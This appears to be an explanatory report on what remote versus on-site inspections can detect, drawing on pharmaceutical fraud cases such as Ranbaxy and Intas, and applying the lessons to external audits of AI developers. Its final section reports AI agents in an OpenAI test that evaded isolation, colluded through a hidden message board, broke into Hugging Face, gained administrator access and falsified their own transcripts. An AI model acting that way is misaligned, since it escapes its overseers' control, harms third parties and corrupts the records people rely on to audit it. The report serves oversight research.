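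As with the factory inspections, this account does not show how many faults the inspectors missed. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter do not say how many findings they made or compare them with the results of on-site visits.

Later figures from MHRA do not fill the gap. They cover bioequivalence studies, which test whether the body absorbs a generic drug as quickly and as fully as the original. Michael McGuinness, the agency's head of laboratory inspections, presented them alongside Ou. His inspectors had carried out 24 inspections since 2019, and between 2019 and 2023 they recorded four critical, 29 major and 169 lesser findings. They inspected only remotely from October 2020 to June 2022, but McGuinness did not report that period's findings separately.

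### Europe's conditions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates inspections of trials of drugs submitted for EU-wide approval, set conditions for remote inspections in June 2020. Inspectors had to decide case by case whether a remote inspection was appropriate and feasible, and EMA's committee on human medicines had to agree. *EMA issues guidance on remote GCP inspections* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the agency expected preparation to be "significantly more demanding" than for a visit. Inspectors had to check early on whether the organisation could give them remote access to its systems and provide technical support throughout.

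ECA's *Remote GCP Inspections* lists the access that EMA wanted inspectors to have, which is much more than a company would reveal by sharing its screen for an hour. Inspectors should be able to open the trial master file, which documents how the sponsor ran the trial, and the electronic case report forms, which hold the data that each clinic sends to the sponsor. They should also be able to review audit trails and activity logs, and save copies of documents.

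EMA ruled out remote inspection of the hospitals and clinics because it did not want to burden their staff during the pandemic, and because national privacy laws could block access to patients' original records. Only the second reason still applied after the pandemic. Under this policy, remote inspectors could compare a sponsor's report with the sponsor's database, but could not check either against doctors' and nurses' notes. If a clinic had invented a patient, the report and the database might still agree.

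An inspection can also damage a trial that is still running. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, and a leak of that information could bias the results. ICMRA found such leaks harder to prevent when inspectors worked remotely. Regulators dealt with the problem by letting only one inspector see the information, limiting access to a single trial site, or looking at the data on a shared screen.

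### The FDA's remote reviews

FDA staff carried out 72 remote assessments in support of applications for new drugs and biological products in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. Many concerned cancer drugs, antivirals or treatments for rare diseases. Sellers (2024), writing from inside the agency, reports in *Remote Regulatory Assessment (RRA) for Marketing Application Review* that the assessments helped the agency judge whether data were reliable and patients had been safe.

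The remote assessments covered less than the on-site inspections, however. Jennifer Adams, who directs the FDA's foreign inspectors of trials and spoke in the same session as Sellers, classed nearly all the remote assessments as limited in coverage and nearly all the inspections as comprehensive. Citeline's *Good Clinical Practice Inspections Take On Narrower Focus During Pandemic* reports that FDA staff cut back their requests for documents and interviews in both.

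The FDA used remote assessment most heavily for bioequivalence studies. GAO counted 321 remote assessments of clinical research between fiscal 2020 and March 2023, most of them at organisations that run these studies. The FDA had decided that many generic drug applications were not urgent enough to justify travel. In fiscal 2021, remote assessments of bioequivalence studies rose 71% while on-site inspections fell 88%, according to Citeline's *US FDA Bioresearch Monitoring Program’s Reliance On Remote Assessment Tools Grows*. The FDA continued to make visits for lifesaving drugs and COVID-19 products. Between March and September 2020, it made 172 urgent inspections of research, compared with 25 of drug factories.

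The FDA used information from remote assessments and other substitutes for visits to approve four applications for brand-name drugs and to evaluate the organisations behind bioequivalence and similar studies of 285 drugs. Some of the reviewers' findings concerned physical conditions. Ou describes a laboratory that kept its reserve samples of a drug in a refrigerator in its testing room, although the rules required a separate area. The reviewers used delivery and study records to account for all of the drug, and concluded that the data were reliable.

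The staff who did remote assessments were less enthusiastic. GAO interviewed 15 of the FDA's roughly 100 research inspectors. Nine preferred visits and none preferred remote assessments, although several saw uses for remote work and the 15 may not be typical. Seven said that getting and reading the documents could take as long as a visit or longer. Some also shared ICMRA's worry that a site could tamper with documents before sending them. An audit trail offers some protection for electronic records, but a paper form filled in last night may look much like one from two years ago, especially in a scan.

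Until 2023, remote assessments of clinical research sites were always voluntary. Congress then gave the FDA the power to demand records from these sites, much as it already could from drug factories. But Gebbia says the agency's remote assessments of individual trial doctors are typically still voluntary.

### How often inspectors find serious faults

*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) covers 2,836 routine trial inspections of doctors, sponsors and contractors from 2017 to 2023. The FDA put only nine of these inspections (0.3%) in its most serious category. But inspectors issued a written list of apparent violations after 17.5% of the visits, although that share fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023.

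GAO reports a 3% rate of serious findings for fiscal years 2012 to 2020, ten times the rate McGuire and colleagues found. GAO's figure includes for-cause inspections, which they left out and which account for most of the serious findings. It also covers earlier years, when the rate was higher.

Both figures probably understate how often inspectors find something that matters. Between 2012 and 2020, reviewers at the FDA's drug center downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections that field staff had recommended for the most serious category. Some downgrades were justified, for instance when a doctor later produced a missing document. Inspectors also could not cite researchers in most generic bioequivalence studies for failing to follow the protocol (the study's written plan) or keep the study's records, because the rules did not require either. A preliminary FDA analysis better shows how much inspections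 matter. For 21% of the brand-name applications that involved inspections in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, reviewers recommended a step such as excluding some of the data or requesting more information.

The seven-year study cannot show whether remote assessments find fewer faults than visits. McGuire and colleagues excluded remote assessments because they are not legally inspections and the FDA did not classify their results. Even if the FDA had classified them, serious findings are too rare for a simple comparison. At a rate of 0.3%, 72 visits would produce about 0.2 serious findings on average, so finding none in the 72 remote assessments would be almost no evidence of how well they worked.

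The most common faults give some idea of what remote inspectors are likely to miss. McGuire and colleagues counted types of fault only for the 99 inspections whose classification changed on review, and most often found departures from the protocol and inadequate records. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller breakdown for 49 sites that the FDA and EMA had both inspected for the same trials. At hospitals and clinics, 43% of the FDA's findings concerned compliance with the protocol, and 28% concerned documentation. At sponsors and contractors, the largest share of its findings (45%) concerned trial management.

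Inspectors can remotely check much of how a sponsor manages a trial, because the evidence is in the sponsor's electronic files. But an inspector may need a patient's medical record to discover that a doctor enrolled someone who did not qualify. Finding the most common kind of fault at hospitals and clinics therefore often requires the records that are hardest to see remotely.

The comparison between the two agencies also shows how much inspections of the same site can differ. Both agencies found protocol faults at 22 of the 25 sites where at least one of them did, but both found faults in handling the trial drug at only 10 of 23. The comparison counted a match whenever both agencies found any fault in the same category, even if the faults were different, so it was a lenient test of agreement. Some of the disagreement came from differences in the agencies' rules. Anyone comparing a remote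 inspection with a visit would therefore need to know how much two visiting teams would have disagreed. Otherwise, they might blame the remote method for ordinary differences between inspectors.

### What regulators still visit for

MHRA has combined remote and on-site work since June 2022. It chooses between them based on a site's record, whether the inspection is routine or responds to a concern, and how well the site suits remote work. Rachel Mead, a senior MHRA trial inspector who spoke alongside Sellers, said the remote-only programme had concentrated on how sponsors oversaw their trials and controlled their electronic systems. The programme's results concerned patients' consent and the reliability of trials' main measurements, among other things, so remote inspectors examined more than minor paperwork.

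The European Medicines Agency (EMA) treats remote inspection as a fallback. Its *Guidance on Remote GCP Inspections During Public Health Threats* (2024) extends the pandemic arrangements to wars, natural disasters and other disruptions that prevent a visit.

The FDA has reserved remote assessment for places it cannot safely reach, such as Ukraine, and for work that consists mostly of reading documents. In 2023 it began a pilot with institutional review boards, the committees that check whether a trial is ethical. Inspectors of these boards typically verify a standard set of documents, which the FDA can request all at once. *Remote Regulatory Assessments for FDA's Postmarketing Safety Compliance Programs* (Stowe and Diak, 2024) describes another pilot, in which the FDA asks drug companies for records of how they handle reports of side effects and uses the records to plan inspections.

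Regulators still visit hospitals and clinics to compare trial data with patients' original records. They also check things that records can't show. At clinics that run the earliest trials in people, inspectors check the emergency trolleys, test the alarms and call buttons, and watch staff give doses and draw blood. Even when patients take part in a trial from home, the FDA wants the doctor in charge to name a physical location where inspectors can access the records, though it accepts interviews by video.

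Many of the hospitals and clinics are abroad. Gebbia reports that 67% of the participants in trials supporting the 54 novel drugs approved in 2023 were outside the United States, but only 36% of the FDA's trial inspections in fiscal 2023 were. FDA officials told GAO that they are more interested in American sites because these show how a drug performs alongside the usual American treatments. The agency can use other countries' inspections of factories in place of its own, but it can't do this for trials because each country inspects them against different requirements. It can use foreign regulators' reports on trials only as background for its own reviews. In 2022 it received 20 documents from those regulators, on 11 applications.

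## How fraud in drug production and trials was detected

Inspectors mostly find carelessness, such as a skipped test or a missing signature. Fraud is harder to find because the people who hold the evidence have altered it, so an inspector may read the records carefully and see nothing wrong. Regulators have still exposed frauds in drug factories and testing laboratories, and these cases suggest what a remote inspector could have found.

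The best-known recent cases are all Indian, partly because India makes and tests so many of the world's generic drugs. Similar fraud has happened in the United States, where several makers of generics were caught in the late 1980s inventing data and bribing FDA officials.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drug maker and sold medicines in more than 150 countries. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called this the largest drug safety settlement yet with a generic manufacturer.

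Much of the case concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. Staff keep samples in a chamber at a fixed temperature and humidity and test some at intervals, for example after three, six, nine and 12 months. The results support the expiry date on the packet. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the subsidiary admitted that some tests took place weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. Staff had also done tests within a few days of each other that should have been months apart. The company had kept samples in a refrigerator before testing without disclosing it. Cold generally slows a drug's decay, so a refrigerated sample might pass a test that a properly stored one would fail. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that Ranbaxy submitted results for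 which no samples existed.

Suspicion began with a different company. In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta Labs, which Ranbaxy had hired to run clinical tests of its AIDS medicine. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019) reports that WHO was acting for the South African government, which was buying the drugs. The inspector found that supposedly separate patients had identical results. (Vimta later said that it had carried out its studies as required.)

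*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes how Rajinder Kumar, the head of research at Ranbaxy, asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators around the world. Kumar then told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some fabricated data. He resigned when the directors would not support his plan to correct the data, and Thakur left in April 2005.

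That August, Thakur wrote to several regulators under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA and agreed to a conference call, and the agency found his information credible. FDA inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and passed it. They returned in February 2006 knowing where to look, and found that staff routinely threw away raw data and that the stability chambers were full of samples with no logbooks to identify them. They also found hundreds of samples in refrigerators.

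These two visits are close to a before-and-after test of what an insider adds, although they cover only one plant, and its practices may have changed between the visits. Surprise cannot explain the second result, because the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. Thakur had warned the agency that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce whatever documents the inspectors requested. An internal FDA memo recommended that inspectors collect documents the same day they requested them, because the informant said staff had fabricated records overnight during earlier inspections.

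The FDA probably had to visit Ranbaxy to find the refrigerators where it kept drug samples, because the company stated in its applications that the samples were stored properly, and its logbooks did not show which samples were in the refrigerators or for how long. After inspectors found them, much of the remaining evidence reached the agency by correspondence, as the FDA (2009) set out in a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive. In August 2006 the company sent corrected reports, which showed that earlier test dates were false. In July 2007 its lawyers forwarded the results of an internal check that had found 1,676 errors in the stability data for 15 approved drug applications.

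FDA staff also caught a discrepancy by comparing two of Ranbaxy's submissions. Both contained "corrected" reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One set recorded that samples had been refrigerated for up to 116 days. The other set, which Ranbaxy sent to another part of the agency about three months later, did not mention refrigeration. Nobody had to visit India to notice this, but without the 2006 inspection Ranbaxy would have had little reason to send either set.

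In March 2008, inspectors found batch records signed by employees who had not been at the plant on the dates shown. A remote inspector could make the same check by comparing batch records with attendance records, provided the company had not falsified both.

The fraud lasted for years. The government's civil claims covered April 2003 to September 2010, and consultants had told Ranbaxy about manufacturing violations as early as 2003. The FDA later asked for another consultant's audits, but the company said they were confidential, and prosecutors went to court in 2008 to get them. The agency was also slow to act on what it knew. It restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy products in September 2008, three years after Thakur first contacted it, and had approved 11 of those products in the meantime.

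Thakur eventually received about $48.6 million from the settlement. But for most of the first two years he had no lawyer, and he hired guards for his home because he feared for his family. Few people would accept such risks, so legal protection for AI developers' staff will affect how much inspectors learn from them.

### Intas

The FDA inspected an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in Gujarat, India, from 22 November to 2 December 2022. Fierce Pharma's *Burn after reading* describes the inspectors' report. On the first day, the inspectors noticed employees tearing up original records. They found a truck loaded with bags of shredded and torn documents, and another bag hidden under a staircase. That bag gave off a strong chemical smell when opened, and the papers inside were wet.

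A general manager told FDA inspectors that someone had spilled acid on the floor and mopped it up with tissues. But a quality control officer told them that a colleague had rushed to tear up test printouts and poured acid over the pieces to destroy the evidence after hearing that inspectors were coming. In *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023), the FDA accepted the officer's account.

The destruction of records aroused suspicion and helped to prove the misconduct. An analyst admitted weighing samples from the same batches of tablets several times without reporting all the results, and said some of the printouts had gone in the trash. The times on the surviving printouts did not match those in the laboratory's database. Inspectors also caught false entries by watching people work and checking their results. One saw a production employee change the recorded time of an operation. Others recounted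 colonies of microbes shortly after an analyst had counted them, and their counts did not match the official record.

A remote inspector would have missed most of this. One of the laboratory's instruments could store results electronically, but staff had not used that function, so the torn printouts were the original data. An inspector who asked for the results by email would have received only what the laboratory chose to keep. Inspectors might have been able to do the interviews by video, but they would not have known to ask about the acid.

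It is hard to tell how long staff had been destroying results. The FDA found that the laboratories had aborted hundreds of test runs since January 2020, but there are innocent reasons to abort a run, and the laboratories had investigated each aborted run.

In May 2023 the FDA inspected a second Intas factory and found a fraud that would have been much easier to detect remotely. Workers there examined injectable drugs by eye for particles and other defects. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-24-12* (2023) reports that since 2021 they had altered their defect counts to keep batches within the rejection limits and avoid an investigation. At least nine workers had repeatedly filled in forms with identical numbers for every type of defect. A single form might have looked normal, but anyone comparing enough of them could have seen the pattern, even from scans.

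### GVK Biosciences and Semler

The other cases concern contract research organisations, which run studies for drug companies. The ones in these cases mainly ran bioequivalence studies, in which volunteers typically take the generic drug on one occasion and the original on another. If the drug levels in their blood differ too much, the generic fails, so both the client and the laboratory have a reason to want a close match. One laboratory may work for dozens of companies, so a fraud discovered there can cast doubt on hundreds of medicines.

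In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad and found that staff had filed one person's heart traces (electrocardiograms) as if they belonged to other volunteers. This had apparently gone on for at least five years. The traces were a safety check and were not used to judge whether the generic drug matched the original. But the European Medicines Agency thought that such systematic manipulation cast doubt on all the site's work, and in January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each strength and form separately.

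The inspectors found the duplicate heart traces in the study files while on site. Heart traces differ from person to person, so an inspector with clear copies of all of them could have found the duplicates remotely. But the inspector would have had to request the traces of many volunteers, which would be an odd request in a study of blood levels unless the inspector already suspected a problem.

FDA inspectors who visited Semler Research in Bangalore in autumn 2015 found that staff had substituted and manipulated blood samples. In April 2016 the agency told drug companies to repeat their Semler studies elsewhere.

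As with accidentally swapped tubes, the laboratory's electronic files may be genuine, because the machine correctly measured the wrong blood, so recalculating the result from the raw data would not expose the substitution. The best remote evidence may be the pattern of the results. Suppose a generic is poorly absorbed, and staff hide this by taking blood from people given the original drug, labelling half of it as the generic and testing both halves. The two sets of results will be suspiciously alike.

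### Data that match too closely

Real measurements vary. People absorb the same drug at different speeds, and a laboratory that tests the same blood sample twice usually gets two slightly different results. People who invent or copy data often leave out some of this variation.

Kathy Spreen, who joined Ranbaxy's American office in 2004, spotted suspicious data without visiting a laboratory. Eban reports that while preparing slides on a diabetes drug, Spreen saw that its blood-concentration data matched those of the brand-name version almost perfectly. She was impressed at first, but about a month later she saw the same thing in the data for an acne drug and began to suspect that someone had made the numbers up. She asked colleagues in India for the underlying data many times, but it never arrived.

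The same idea works for comparing volunteers with one another. The table gives invented blood concentrations, in nanograms per millilitre, for three people who took the same dose.

| Hours after dose | Volunteer A | Volunteer B | Volunteer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 65 | 43 |
| 2 | 88 | 70 | 87 |
| 4 | 61 | 52 | 62 |
| 8 | 27 | 34 | 27 |
| 12 | 12 | 19 | 12 |

Volunteer B's figures differ from Volunteer A's by between 15% and 58%, which is normal for two different people. Volunteer C's figures all differ from A's by less than 3%. That is close even for two tests of the same blood, so someone may have tested A's blood twice or copied A's numbers and changed a few digits.

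The match is more surprising the less often it would happen by chance. Suppose two unrelated volunteers' measurements at any given hour fall within 3% of each other one time in 20. If the five measurements were independent, a whole curve would match by chance in one pair out of 3.2 million (20^5). A study of 40 volunteers has 780 pairs, so about one honest study in 4,100 would include such a match.

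But the measurements are not independent, because someone with a high level after two hours will probably still have a high level after four. If the five measurements are only as informative as three independent ones, the chance of a match for each pair rises to one in 8,000, and about one honest study in ten would contain a match. A single matching pair is therefore a reason to ask for the raw data. Several matching pairs in one study, or the same curve in studies for different clients, would be much stronger evidence. An analyst can count how often close matches occur in trustworthy studies of the same drug instead of guessing at these probabilities.

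In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021), FDA rejected all clinical and laboratory studies from Panexcell Clinical Lab and Synchron Research Services. FDA was concerned that blood-concentration data from supposedly different people were implausibly similar. Fierce Biotech's *FDA asks pharmas to repeat studies done at 2 Indian CROs* attributes the agency's doubts to inspections in November 2019 and to its own analysis of data the companies had produced for several drug applications.

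The FDA already held those data, so its staff could look for similarities without visiting either laboratory. That might not have been enough to settle the matter, because matching curves show that something is wrong with a study, but not whether staff copied numbers, swapped tubes or made an honest labelling mistake. The FDA had inspected Synchron for five days and put its concerns to the company in writing. It based its conclusions on the inspection report and the company's replies, the last of which came in April 2021.

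The FDA rejected all of the two laboratories' studies, so it did not have to establish when the problems began. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating* put the number of affected generic drug applications at 100 to 200. The FDA stopped rating these drugs as substitutes for the originals and gave companies 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies or withdraw the products.

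An inspection of Synapse Labs in Pune found irregularities in study data and weaknesses in the laboratory's documentation and computer systems, and the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending medicines that depended on its studies. Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* reports that the FDA followed Europe's lead. In June 2024 the FDA wrote to Synapse about the reliability of its data, and drug companies had to repeat the studies elsewhere. A remote inspector could find weaknesses like those in the documentation and computer systems, but "irregularities" is too vague to show what was falsified, for how long, or whether inspectors had to visit to get the decisive evidence.

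The problem has continued since the Synchron and Panexcell cases. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Issues Notice to Pharmaceutical Companies Regarding the CRO Raptim Research* (2025) describes a similar FDA notice about Raptim, another Indian contractor, and compares it with those cases. The Raptim notice concerned in vitro studies, which use laboratory equipment in place of volunteers.

A regulator can easily run statistical checks on every application it receives. But these checks mainly catch copying and careless invention, and a forger who knows about them can add realistic variation. Some frauds would produce realistic data without that effort. Ranbaxy scientists told Thakur's team that they had been instructed to use the brand-name drug in place of the company's own in bioequivalence tests. If volunteers take the brand-name drug both times, the measurements are real and vary naturally. To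 detect the substitution, an inspector would need an insider or a sample of the pills that the volunteers took.

### What surprise adds

The FDA usually inspects American drug factories without notice, but it has generally warned foreign ones weeks or months ahead. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives practical reasons for this, including visas, translators, investigators' safety and the high cost of a wasted trip. The warning gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as Ranbaxy's managers did in early 2006.

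In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections at drug factories in India and China. According to GAO, a visit counts as unannounced if the factory gets no more than 72 hours' notice, and some get less than an hour. The FDA plans to do about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. It will compare the number and type of violations found, the costs, and the obstacles to arriving unannounced.

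By May 2024 the agency had begun 142 of these inspections, 110 of them unannounced. An internal evaluation of the first phase in India mostly produced practical lessons. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business. Staff at another, which was already on import alert, said they were not ready for an inspection. For the investigators' safety, the FDA also decided to send two on each unannounced visit instead of the usual one, which made the pilot more expensive.

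According to Sweeney, the pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025, and the FDA was still evaluating it. The agency does not appear to have published a comparison of findings from announced and unannounced visits, so the pilot does not yet show how much more fraud inspectors find when they arrive unannounced.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, medicines and other medical products. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Food and Medical Facilities* cites the agency's statement that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice. This is a reason to inspect foreign factories closely, but it does not show that surprise helps, because it compares foreign factories with domestic ones rather than unannounced visits with announced ones.

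Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that 47% of the 139 inspections by the FDA's India office in fiscal 2025 were unannounced, compared with 87% of 76 in fiscal 2026 as of August 2026. The China office's share rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114 over the same periods. The India office did about as many unannounced inspections in both periods (about 65 and 66), so its share rose mostly because it did fewer announced ones. The China office roughly doubled its unannounced inspections, from about 36 to 70.

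This expansion could make the pilot harder to interpret. If nearly all visits are unannounced, few announced ones remain for comparison, and those may be to unusual factories. The comparison would also be misleading if the FDA made unannounced visits mainly to factories it already suspected.

Until there are results, the case for surprise inspections rests on how they should work. They give a company less time to forge missing records or coach its staff, and they let inspectors see something closer to an ordinary day. They do not stop people from destroying evidence, which takes only minutes. The Intas employee reportedly began tearing up printouts after hearing that inspectors were coming. The scraps were still there when the inspectors arrived, but with several weeks' warning the laboratory could have thrown them away.

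Live video is poorly suited to surprise inspections because the company has to set up cameras and connections. An inspector who already had read-only access to a company's electronic logs could examine them at any time without giving notice. An automatic copy held outside the company would be better, since staff could not delete it when they heard that an inspection had begun.

### What the known cases can support

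These cases include only detected frauds, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of fraud each method catches. Suppose 60 laboratories crudely copy blood curves and 40 secretly give volunteers the original drug. If regulators use statistical screening and catch 20 of the copiers and none of the others, the published record will contain 20 cases of copying. Screening will look excellent, although it missed 80 of the 100 frauds.

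The record is also biased towards on-site visits. Regulators did little remote inspection before 2020, so it could hardly have exposed Ranbaxy, GVK or Semler. The first signal a regulator reports also may not be what first raised suspicion, because an inspection that looks routine may have followed a confidential tip, which the agency would have good reason to keep quiet.

Subject to those limits, inspectors visited the site in every one of these cases before regulators took their main action against the company. None of the cases is known to have been exposed and proved by remote inspection alone. But a visit did not always find fraud, as the clean result at Paonta Sahib in 2004 shows. Some of the important evidence was also not physical. Someone with enough of the original data can find copied heart traces, repeated defect counts and matching blood curves from a desk, if they think to compare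 the data.

In each of the better-documented cases, investigators obtained evidence that the company had not selected for them. At Ranbaxy an insider told them where to look, and at Intas they opened the rubbish bags. With Panexcell and Synchron, the FDA tested the submitted data for a pattern that the laboratories had presumably not expected anyone to check. Remote inspectors who rely on documents chosen by the company lack this advantage, as do on-site inspectors who keep to the company's planned tour.

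## Reviewing an AI developer's records and interviewing its staff from outside

An outsider checking whether an AI developer followed its own safety procedures has to rely mostly on the developer's records. The procedures are often public. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether staff follow the framework.

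*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company that had promised little could pass easily.

The reviewer first has to turn the framework's promises into specific actions that can be checked. One of the paper's examples is a promise to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough to use) accurate after release. To keep that promise, the company might name two people to monitor the safety case, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls. Some promises are too loose to test because a company could hardly break them. For example, Anthropic wrote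 in its framework in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions.

### Four types of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four types. The table shows what each type could add in a case where a framework requires a safety committee to read a model's test results before approving its release.

| Type | Examples | What it could show about the release |
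|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Who had the job of approving it |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Whether someone approved it, and when |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, meetings, walkthroughs | Whether the committee had read the results or was rushed |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the results supported the decision |

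Structural information alone gives little assurance, because it describes how the company intends to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues expect technical information to produce the most reliable findings, because reviewers can compare claims with data from the systems. Sharing it also exposes the most secrets. They cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

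A reviewer could get almost everything in the table over a secure connection. The main exceptions are operational, such as casual conversations with staff and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer physically follows a piece of work from start to finish.

By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was yet checking compliance with safety frameworks. Outsiders mostly tested particular models or certified a company's security.

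### METR's reviews of risk reports

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions it planned for the public version. METR obtained more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, to follow up on the report's arguments. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Because METR had read the redacted passages, it could also comment on Anthropic's decisions to redact them.

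METR used much the same method for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence used in the earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The updated review also takes into account revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

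These reviews are good evidence that an outsider can find holes in a developer's argument by reading documents and asking questions, neither of which requires a visit. They protect less well against omissions. Anthropic wrote the argument and supplied the evidence, and METR judged whether the evidence supported the argument. If Anthropic had left out an embarrassing incident, its argument might have looked stronger, and METR might have had no reason to ask about the incident.

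The reviews are also voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

METR has also produced its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than evaluators had previously had. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. In a summary, METR (2026) said the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

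### The investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of outsiders reviewing a developer's records is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents left two sets of records, the message board and the transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning.

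Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's investigation. OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It has said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

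The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask the company to assemble data for them. They also could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also supplied nearly everything the agents had posted on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. On the second visit, METR checked the transcripts against the messages by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could at first match only three of them. OpenAI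 repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had used a simple rule to select agents that had interacted with the message board. METR drew another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them and identified the likely author of six more. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. METR learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though every case it found was a small and obvious test.

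The investigators studied less than a third of the relevant activity over two visits. They could measure the gap because they had a second record to compare with the first. METR had asked for broader data before the second visit, but OpenAI said that would take substantial extra time, and METR had offered to go ahead without it. METR does not suggest that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone, and searching for signs of intrusion is a natural way to begin.

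Some doubts remained. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board in any important way, but could not rule it out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, which OpenAI copied the next day. The AI agents that did much of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

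OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its findings.

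Commenters on the LessWrong forum objected that the team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was too small, its questions were too narrow and future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. One replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when the first data was inadequate. Both points are fair, since OpenAI was more open than it had to be but could have stopped after the first visit.

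OpenAI wrote a separate account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that his team had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and that checking it was outside their remit.

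### What a random sample can find

A reviewer can rarely read everything, and does not need to if the sample is random. Suppose a developer has 10,000 logs of its AI agents' work, and 100 of them (1%) show that staff ignored a serious alarm. If the reviewer reads 300 logs chosen at random, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.99^300, or 5%, so the chance of finding at least one such log is about 95%.

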